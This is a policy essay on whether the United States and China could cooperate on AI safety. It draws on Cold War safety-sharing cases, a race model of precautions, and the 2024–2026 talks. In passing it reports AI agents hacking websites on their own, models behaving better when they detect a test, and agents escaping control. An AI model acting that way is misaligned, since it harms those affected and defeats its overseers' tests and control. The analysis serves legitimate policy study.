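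Ideology affects some AI safety tests far more than others. China's rules for public AI services require developers to check whether a model will produce content that undermines the state or the socialist system, and an American laboratory would not accept that as a measure of safety. The two countries therefore cannot agree on a test that covers everything either government calls unsafe. They don't disagree in this way about whether a model should help someone make nerve gas, so a shared test for that ability alone is much more realistic. Writing it together would still be delicate, because a detailed set of questions and correct answers could itself help someone make the gas.

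## Sharing safety knowledge with an adversary

A shared test for nerve-gas knowledge would require experts to tell a rival some of what they know. Governments have sometimes shared knowledge with an enemy to reduce the risk of accidents involving its weapons, ships or reactors.

### Reasons to help and reasons to refuse

A government can't control its rival's weapons but may suffer from their accidental or unauthorized use, so helping the rival prevent it is a form of self-defense. If a rogue Soviet officer had fired a missile at New York, it would have killed as many people as one that Moscow had ordered, and the United States might have retaliated before learning that the launch was unauthorized.

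One objection to sharing safety knowledge is that it may strengthen the rival. Engineers who explain how to stop a warhead from going off by accident may have to explain how the warhead works. Even harmless advice saves the rival time and money, which it can spend on more weapons.

Critics also worry that a rival with safer weapons will take more risks with them. Suppose a rival keeps 100 missiles ready to fire, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an unauthorized launch. The total risk is about 1 percent a year. A lock that removes four-fifths of the danger cuts this to 0.2 percent. But if the lock makes the rival's leaders comfortable enough to keep 600 missiles ready, the risk rises to 1.2 percent, higher than before the lock was shared. The rival would have to expand its ready force more than fivefold to cancel out the lock's benefit and increase the total risk, or more than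 double it if the lock removed only half the danger.

American experience gives this worry some support. The United States kept adding nuclear weapons in Europe after it began fitting them with locks, and had about 7,000 there by the end of the 1960s, though NATO had other reasons for wanting them. But unsafe weapons don't necessarily make leaders careful. In 1962 Khrushchev sent short-range nuclear warheads to Cuba without such locks.

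In practice, governments have limited the danger by choosing carefully what to share.

| Case | What the parties shared | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Locks on nuclear weapons, early 1960s | The idea of a coded lock and its basic design | How to build one into a warhead |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Rules, signals and complaints about dangerous encounters | Naval plans and the positions of submerged submarines |
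| Apollo–Soyuz, 1975 | Exact specifications for the parts that met, and some accounts of failures | Much of the design of each side's spacecraft and rockets |
| Accident notification, 1986 | The time, place and likely spread of a radioactive release | Accidents with nuclear weapons, unless a government chooses to report them |
| Reactor operators' association, 1989 | Reports of faults, and visits to one another's plants | The detailed findings, which outsiders can't see |

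### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, where sometimes only a few American guards prevented an allied crew from taking control of a bomb. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech meant partly for a Soviet audience.

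The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this case and later ones in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that wanting to help a rival isn't enough, because much depends on how complex the technology is. The early locks were simple enough that Americans could explain what they did without revealing details of the weapons they protected, and Soviet engineers could build their own.

Later locks were part of a warhead's internal electronics, so explaining the locks meant discussing the warhead. Engineers also learn much of what they know about such systems through practice and can't easily write it down. To pass it on, specialists from both countries have to work together, often for years. Each government must then let its weapons scientists meet the enemy's, which gives domestic opponents much more to object to than a speech does.

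Russia got the most extensive help. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and the directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992. In December 1994 the governments agreed to share information on the safety and security of warheads. The United States also paid for safer containers and rail cars, and better fences and alarms at nuclear sites. The scientists' earlier contacts made this easier, but it also helped that Russia was weaker and friendlier than the Soviet Union had been.

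Cooperation with China went less far. China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, and was eager to learn from the United States after the political opening of the early 1970s, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). In the 1990s it also wanted to learn about weapon locks, but the Clinton administration would not share the technology. In 1999 a House of Representatives committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended.

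After September 2001 the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, on items such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. It did not provide the locks it uses on its own nuclear weapons. American lawyers saw legal obstacles to helping a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its weapons, and Pakistani officials feared that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons.

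Hostility alone can't explain this pattern. McNaughton spoke two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when relations with Moscow were far worse than relations with China in the mid-1990s or with Pakistan in 2001. That supports Ding's emphasis on complexity. But there are only a few cases, all of them American decisions, and the recipients wanted different things. The Soviet Union got an idea, while China and Pakistan wanted a working device and could already read about the idea by then. The idea's effect on Soviet behavior is also unclear, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control of nuclear weapons.

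### Rules for ships at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed one another. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two navies signed an agreement in May 1972. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith writes that the negotiations took only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs discussed practical matters and avoided political attention.

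Under the agreement, ships stay clear of the other side's formations, signal what they are about to do, and don't aim guns or missiles at each other in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies meet every year to discuss complaints in private. Most of these terms solve a coordination problem, since a captain who signals a turn reveals very little and is less likely to lose the ship. The Soviet Union also wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the United States refused because they would have restricted its surveillance.

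Dangerous encounters became less common, though they did not stop. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea. Safety rules work poorly when one side wants the other to feel unsafe. The United States and China agreed on similar rules in 2014, yet in October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft over two years. China objects to surveillance flights near its coast, and a frightening encounter is one way to discourage them.

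### A shared docking system

American and Soviet spacecraft could not dock with each other in the 1960s, so neither country could rescue the other's crew from orbit. Both countries docked their ships by pushing a probe on one into a cone on the other, but American and Soviet parts didn't fit together, and two ships with probes could not join at all. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to a joint flight with a new docking system.

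The engineers designed a ring with three guide plates that could lock onto an identical ring, so either ship could take the active role in docking. They had to agree exactly on the surfaces that touched but not on the machinery behind them. The Americans used hydraulic shock absorbers and the Soviets used an electromechanical system. The United States also built an airlock to connect the ships, because Apollo's crew breathed nearly pure oxygen at low pressure while Soyuz carried a mixture closer to ordinary air. An Apollo and a Soyuz docked on July 17, 1975.

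Each crew's safety depended partly on the other side's equipment, which gave both governments a reason to discuss failures they would normally have kept quiet. When a Soviet launch failed that April, NASA asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials said the rocket was an older type than the one they would use for the joint flight.

The project shows how a common standard can limit what engineers need to disclose. It did little for relations between the two countries. In 1982 President Reagan let the agreement on space cooperation lapse in response to martial law in Poland. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995, when they used a later version of the same Soviet design.

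### After Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to warn others at once of a reactor accident that could spread significant radiation across its borders. Fallout would probably reveal such an accident anyway, so a government that hid it would gain little more than a few days of secrecy. The convention makes reports of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, which made it easier for the nuclear powers to accept.

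In August 1986, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna an unusually detailed account of the Chernobyl accident. They put most of the blame on the operators and said much less about flaws in the reactor, including control rods that could briefly increase its power when operators inserted them to shut it down. The experts largely accepted this account and had to revise their conclusions in 1992. Soviet officials had also kept earlier warning signs from the people who ran the plant. A rival that shares safety information may therefore leave out the most embarrassing details, which may be the ones others most need to know.

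In May 1989, reactor operators from both blocs met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Members report faults to one another and send experienced staff to inspect one another's plants. An accident anywhere can turn the public against all reactors, so even an operator with no interest in Soviet welfare gained from safer Soviet plants. The association keeps its reviews confidential, which makes members more willing to admit mistakes but prevents the public from judging whether they have corrected them. The Japanese company that ran the Fukushima plant was a member when three of the plant's reactors melted down in 2011.

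### Which AI safety research rivals could share

AI safety knowledge also ranges from simple to complex. A laboratory can tell a rival in one sentence that some models behave better when they detect a test, but helping the rival build a system to catch such models would probably require access to the rival's models and staff.

But even a simple idea about AI safety is not always safe to share because, unlike the lock on a bomb, it may make the technology more powerful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". Evaluators use such instructions to find out the most a model can do, but the same words made models considerably better at many tasks. Another example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can make it both less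 harmful and more useful.

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of work for four risks. Joint work might advance AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in a shared system.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
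| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly write down what everyone already knows. Verification methods confirm a claim about a system and don't usually improve the system. A rival could hide a way to fake compliance in a verification tool, but developers could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws. Sharing computers is riskier because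 people can use them for almost anything. Sharing evaluations can reveal what a government knows about weapons or about weaknesses in its own networks.

This complicates the point that testing methods are easier to agree on than limits. Two governments may have no reason to cheat on a common test for hacking ability and still be unwilling to write it together, because the questions would reveal what each side's experts know. Tests for false or biased answers don't have this problem. The risk therefore depends more on what is being tested than on the act of testing, and a single rating for all evaluations hides this difference.

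The ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement. Protocols get good ratings partly because Bucknall and colleagues assume that negotiators will leave out anything sensitive. They did not compare benefits, so the safest area may be the least useful. Several have taken part in talks between Chinese and Western scientists or work for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes such talks, so they may be more hopeful about cooperation than a defense ministry.

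RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which draws on the case of permissive action links, is more cautious. It recommends that the United States consider talks on risk management and incident reporting but probably avoid technical cooperation, because help with safety might also advance China's AI. It agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols but leaves much less room for joint work on verification, which matters if rivals have to develop verification equipment together.

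### Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists have gone further than their governments in describing what China and the West should do together. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Bengio in Montreal and Russell at Berkeley. The group has met five times, most recently in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

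The early meetings were mostly about losing control of AI. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines", including a ban on systems that can copy and improve themselves without human approval. That September in Venice, they added that developers should have to show their own governments that a system won't cross such lines, and that countries could restrict market access for those that break global standards. The text appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The *Special Edition* of a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, covering the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reported that scientists meeting alongside the conference had again called for red lines. At the conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that self-improving AI could escape control. Some people with access to Chinese leaders evidently share the worry.

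In London, the scientists warned about criminals and terrorists. They said that within a year people with very limited means would have some hacking abilities that only states had possessed before, and that biological misuse would soon follow (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). The United States and China therefore share an interest in stopping such attacks, much as the Cold War superpowers shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries.

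The London signatories asked for little technical exchange between governments. Each leading country would build its own capacity to test models for hacking and biological dangers. Governments and developers would agree on legally binding levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release. But the signatories called arrangements to share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders "essential". That may be hard to achieve because the United States and China also hack each other, and a government that explains how it detected a criminal's attack may help its rival's spies avoid detection.

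A broader group produced the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities. More than 100 experts from eleven countries had met that April to discuss them, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed a second meeting in May 2026. Its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean testing institutes, but nobody from the American government's testing center. All the contributors took part as individuals, so their agreement does not bind companies or governments.

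The Singapore Consensus argues that rivals often have a mutual interest in research on managing AI's risks, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. It compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete but work together on aviation safety. The comparison makes cooperation between the United States and China look too easy, because Boeing and Airbus are based in allied countries and regulators can ground either company's aircraft.

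The contributors also want harder tests of models' hacking ability and studies of how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Agreeing that such tests are necessary reveals almost nothing to an adversary, but exchanging them would carry the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

The 2026 edition gave more practical detail on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, than on any other topic. With advice from leading developers, the contributors set out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Most of these principles are the kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues consider safe to share. But the contributors say that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the use of agents. If shared research removes those doubts, companies and probably armies will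 use more agents, so both old objections to helping a rival apply.

According to the same contributors, developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with methods they already had, which limits what sharing knowledge can achieve. A Soviet officer in 1962 might not have known that a coded lock was possible, but a company that releases a model without known safeguards usually lacks a reason to add them, and more research from abroad won't give it one.

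Contact between experts may still be worth maintaining because, as RAND points out, earlier meetings between specialists can make cooperation possible when governments want it. The United States and China opened a nuclear security center near Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from both countries met there again in July 2026, according to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. On AI, Chinese and European experts held four rounds of talks in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Washington and Beijing have had much less official contact. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that when Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, their officials had not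 held one for two years.

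## AI safety agreements between the United States and China

The agreements that the American and Chinese governments can reach depend partly on how badly each wants to keep the other from getting ahead in AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this rivalry. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first very powerful AI system, and each can gain speed by taking fewer precautions.

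### A race in which precautions cost time

Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent and resources. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
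| It wins, and its system is safe | 1 |
| Another team wins, and that team's system is safe | 1 − e |
| The winner's system causes a disaster | 0 |

Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" (e) to mean how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe system would be as bad as a disaster.

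Suppose an American and a Chinese team know each other's capabilities, the American team is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the American team chose a safety level of 0.8, the Chinese team could overtake it by going just below 0.5. The Chinese team would take that risk, because winning would be worth almost 0.5 to it and losing only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The American team can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.6. The Chinese team would then have to go below 0.3 to win, which is worth no more than the 0.3 it gets by losing. The American team wins with a 40 percent chance of disaster, although both teams would have been better off in a safer race.

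In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 1, the American team in this example would cut its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over many possible races, in which each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum. Their formulas give these results for two teams and a maximum of 1:

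| What the teams know | Average risk of disaster | If e = 1 | If e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 1 − 1/(2e), or 0 if e is 0.5 or less | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 1 − 2/(3 + 3e) | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 1 − [1 − (1 − e)³]/(3e) | 67% | 42% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead chooses its precautions for an average race. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind will reduce its precautions to stay in front. More teams also increase the risk when none of them know anything about capabilities. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk in the first row rises from 50 to 80 percent.

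The United States and China can't return to complete ignorance, because their companies release models and publish test scores. They can realistically choose only whether each side knows mostly its own position or both sides know both positions. At an enmity of 0.5, sharing this information reduces the average risk from 56 to 42 percent. At an enmity of 1, sharing makes no difference in this example, and it increases the risk if skill matters more to the result than haste does. Whether it is wise for a country to tell a rival about its abilities therefore depends on how hostile the two sides are.

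Ideology would enter the model through enmity, e. An American who expects a Chinese victory to spread one-party rule permanently will have an e close to 1, and so will a Chinese leader who expects an American victory to end Communist Party rule. But fear of the other side's army would raise e in the same way, so the model can't separate the effects of ideology and power. It also leaves out values of e above 1, which would describe a government that preferred a disaster to its rival's success.

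### What later models add and leave out

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models technology races between states. In the model, better safety engineering can fail to make the race safer, because each state may use the extra margin of safety to go faster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager, examines the effect of information and allows for the possibility that the more capable side loses. In this model, knowing a rival's capabilities is not always harmful, and its effect depends partly on how decisive an advantage in capability is.

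*To regulate or not* (2019) models the AI race as many steps. A team that ignores safety at a step saves money and moves faster, but the more often it does this, the more likely it is to suffer a setback. The setback hurts only the careless team, so the model fits a failed product better than a disaster that harms everyone. Such a setback also gives each team a stronger reason to be careful than a shared disaster would.

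In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race responded to what their opponent had just done and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. In the 2013 model, only the winner builds anything dangerous, so a loser's recklessness does no harm. If a trailing country's systems can also escape control or help terrorists, a wider lead might make the leader more careful but the trailing country more dangerous. It is uncertain how far a laboratory game applies to governments, but they also tend to take risks when they think they are losing.

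An agreement to share the winnings would work like a reduction in enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extended the race model with a promise by every company to give away a share of any enormous profits. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half, and the losers regard those gifts as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The race proceeds as if enmity were 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.63. When both sides' capabilities are known, the average risk of disaster falls from 67 to about 49 percent. Bova and colleagues admit that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The problem is worse between states, because no court could make the winning government pay.

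All of these models assume each side is a single decision-maker. In practice, companies choose most of the precautions, and a government that wants more of them has to persuade or compel its own developers. The models also take the level of enmity as given, so they can't show whether talks would reduce it or sanctions would increase it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that enmity could grow during a race because racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

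### Official talks from Geneva to Washington

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterward they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two governments never held a second round of talks under Biden.

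In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. The Lima statement did not provide for inspections or further talks, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. The Chinese commerce ministry said the first session took place in September during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in Manhattan (Qazinform, *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*). Bessent said the next step would be to define common procedures for threats such as AI agents that nobody can control, and criminals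 or terrorists who use AI for hacking or biological weapons.

Putting trade officials in charge of the AI talks has some advantages, because they meet often and have the authority to make bargains. But it also ties the talks to a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027, and neither Bessent nor He specializes in weapons or computer security.

Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own text on the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to both texts, there will be a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese government wrote "in November". The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still used the term AI.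 These differences are minor in themselves, but together they show that the governments had exchanged promises without negotiating a detailed common document.

Neither text defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an event would have to be to count as one, or what each side would have to tell the other.

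Trump made clear that he was offering very little beyond the AI safety channel. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". In the race model, a large lead allows a team to take full precautions. By that reasoning, Trump's confidence is an argument for more caution at home, though not for helping China catch up.

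### The Shenzhen meeting

Time was short at the September talks, so the two governments planned to take up specific issues at the next round in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished an account of their plans by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media outlet run by China's state broadcaster. The two sides would discuss how to grade risks and what counts as a serious loss of control. They would also decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what would happen if someone failed to report. Another aim was to bring more countries into the discussion, which the Trump administration is unlikely to want.

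Bessent described a somewhat different agenda on November 10. He expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel was not yet working, and the governments still relied on direct contact between senior officials, people familiar with the talks told Reuters, according to the Greek site To Thema. They did not explain the delay.

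Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on the military use of AI. His fullest account is in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The ministry's statement mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

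| Meeting | What the governments published | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing that goes much further |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Bessent: common procedures for runaway agents, hacking and biological weapons would come next |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China: the two countries should coordinate and keep AI under human control | Bessent: no major military operation without a human involved |

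Bessent was probably describing a real conversation, because he had traveled with Trump and his version is compatible with the Chinese text. The understanding he described covers far more military activity than the Lima statement, but it is weaker because it was spoken and the public account of it is one side's description on television. A later American or Chinese official could deny it existed or remember it differently.

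Trump and Xi also spoke about international rules in opposite terms. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination, while Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not permit it. Mint reports that Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations. Trump's two remarks are consistent if he meant that each country should regulate its own developers. Because China is behind, Xi loses little by calling for coordination, and the call appeals to the many governments that have no leading AI companies.

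The next round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December there was no public sign that it had taken place, though it may have happened quietly or been postponed. On December 1 the Chinese commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese AI. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14–15.

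### The dispute over copied models

One dispute behind these talks is over distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't have to break into anything or see the stronger model's internal workings. American developers forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, but this use can be hard to tell from ordinary heavy use.

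OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy its models. In September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, and developers everywhere use it, though usually on their own models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one reason among several. People outside the companies cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because Chinese engineers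 have also made advances of their own.

The argument is now part of a wider dispute over the alleged theft of trade secrets. The US Treasury has sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups and their investors over the alleged theft. China's commerce ministry called the allegation baseless in a December 1 statement, quoted in United Daily News' *美政府示警大陸投資風險*.

Americans can use the race model to argue that stopping the copying would improve safety. In the earlier example, an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3 allow a safety level of 0.6. If copying halves the lead, the safety level also halves, and the risk of disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent. But if sanctions protect the lead and double enmity, the risk also rises to 70 percent. The argument works only if the measures preserve more of the lead, in proportion, than they add to hostility, and no one has a good way to measure that. Copying also raises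 a safety concern that doesn't depend on the race, because a company can copy a model's abilities without adding the safeguards that the original developer built around them.

Distillation also makes technical cooperation harder. Good test questions with expert answers are useful training material, so a government that suspects its rival of copying will hesitate to share them. A developer that blocks suspicious accounts may shut out Chinese researchers who want to study its models' safety.

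### Four possible agreements

Judging by the talks so far, the two governments might reach firmer agreements on four subjects. The obstacles differ considerably by subject.

| Possible agreement | What each side gains | What each must reveal | How ideology enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack | That something went wrong, and roughly where | Secrecy about failures, and disputes over whether political content counts |
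| Limits on military use | Less chance that a machine's error starts a war | Almost nothing for a promise, a great deal for a check | Very little, since both governments want to control their own forces |
| Shared tests | Earlier warning that a model could help criminals or terrorists | How each side looks for dangerous abilities | A lot for political content, little for weapons |
| Limits on development | Less chance of a disaster caused by haste | Where the large computer clusters are and what they do | It raises the fear of the other side's victory, and so the temptation to cheat |

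An agreement to notify each other of AI incidents is the most promising because both sides would benefit immediately. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites on their own, including an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power network, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had sent them. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the researcher Christopher LaRoche has raised this problem. A quick, believable message could prevent retaliation and would reveal little that the victim was not about to discover.

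A channel for reporting runaway AI agents could be abused, because the United States and China also hack each other on purpose. A government that was caught could falsely blame a runaway agent, and after one or two such messages the other side would stop believing any of them. The channel would be more credible if the sender also had to provide evidence the other side could check, such as records of what the agent had done and proof that its developer had shut it down. This evidence would reveal more than a message alone, so developers would want to know in advance how much they might have to hand over.

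China's political system also complicates crisis communication. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials tend to treat communication in a crisis as something to grant or withhold, and junior officials may need permission before they answer. An AI agent can do a lot of damage during that delay. It would help to connect technical staff who can exchange facts without speaking for their governments. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same Straits Times article, similarly asks who will sit at each end of the line. The two militaries are still discussing crisis communication, and held a fourth round of talks on November 2–3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

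Limits on military use of AI look easy to agree on because neither government wants a machine to start a war. The Communist Party insists on absolute control of the Chinese army, which gives it an ideological reason to keep military decisions away from computers. American policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. A promise to observe such limits is worth having, but it does little to restrain either government because both would have observed them anyway.

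Deciding what to prohibit is difficult. Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any" military decision by AI and that no "major" operation should start without a human. American and Chinese warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. A ban on any decision made without a human would cover these guns, but a ban limited to major operations probably would not. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to approve each strike.

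Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies. A side that secretly left people out of these decisions would gain that speed. The other side couldn't check, because a software setting may be all that determines whether a weapon waits for approval, and inspectors who read the software would learn how to defeat the weapon. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The two governments could most usefully write down the narrow cases in which neither would gain much from speed. Nuclear launch is one, and they have already agreed on it. An attack on the other side's early-warning satellites might be another.

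Shared tests would benefit the two countries in different ways. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, and users can then remove the safeguards. The United States would benefit if Chinese developers tested whether these models could help users make biological weapons before releasing them, because nobody can recall a model after its release. China would learn from American experience with testing and gain some protection against criminals who use American models. However, writing the test questions together would reveal secrets.

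Bessent's phrase "best practices" could cover a safer exchange, in which each government explains its testing procedure but keeps the questions secret. It could disclose, for example, how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and who grades the answers. The results would be less comparable, because a country could make its own questions easy. Writing in Caixin in November 2026, Gilad Abiri proposed going further and having the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would turn tests into obligations and bring back the temptation to cheat.

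Agreements to limit development offer the largest benefit but are the least likely. They take two forms, which people often confuse. The first lets development continue but requires both sides to take full precautions. In the race model's example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, these precautions raise the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the other side's from 0.3 to 0.5. Trump's complaint that China wants to stop American progress doesn't apply to this form, because the leader still wins.

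But the side that is behind can cheat by secretly cutting its safety level to just below 0.7. It would then win the race and get almost 0.7, instead of the 0.5 it would get by complying. With an enmity of 1, it would get nothing by complying and almost 0.7 by cheating. It has a reason to cheat unless the lead is at least as large as the enmity. In this model the leader doesn't need inspecting, because lowering its safety level would only endanger a victory it already expects. If Trump is right about who is ahead, the agreement would depend mainly on inspecting China, whose government has more to lose from inspection. In reality neither side can be sure of its position, so both would want inspectors.

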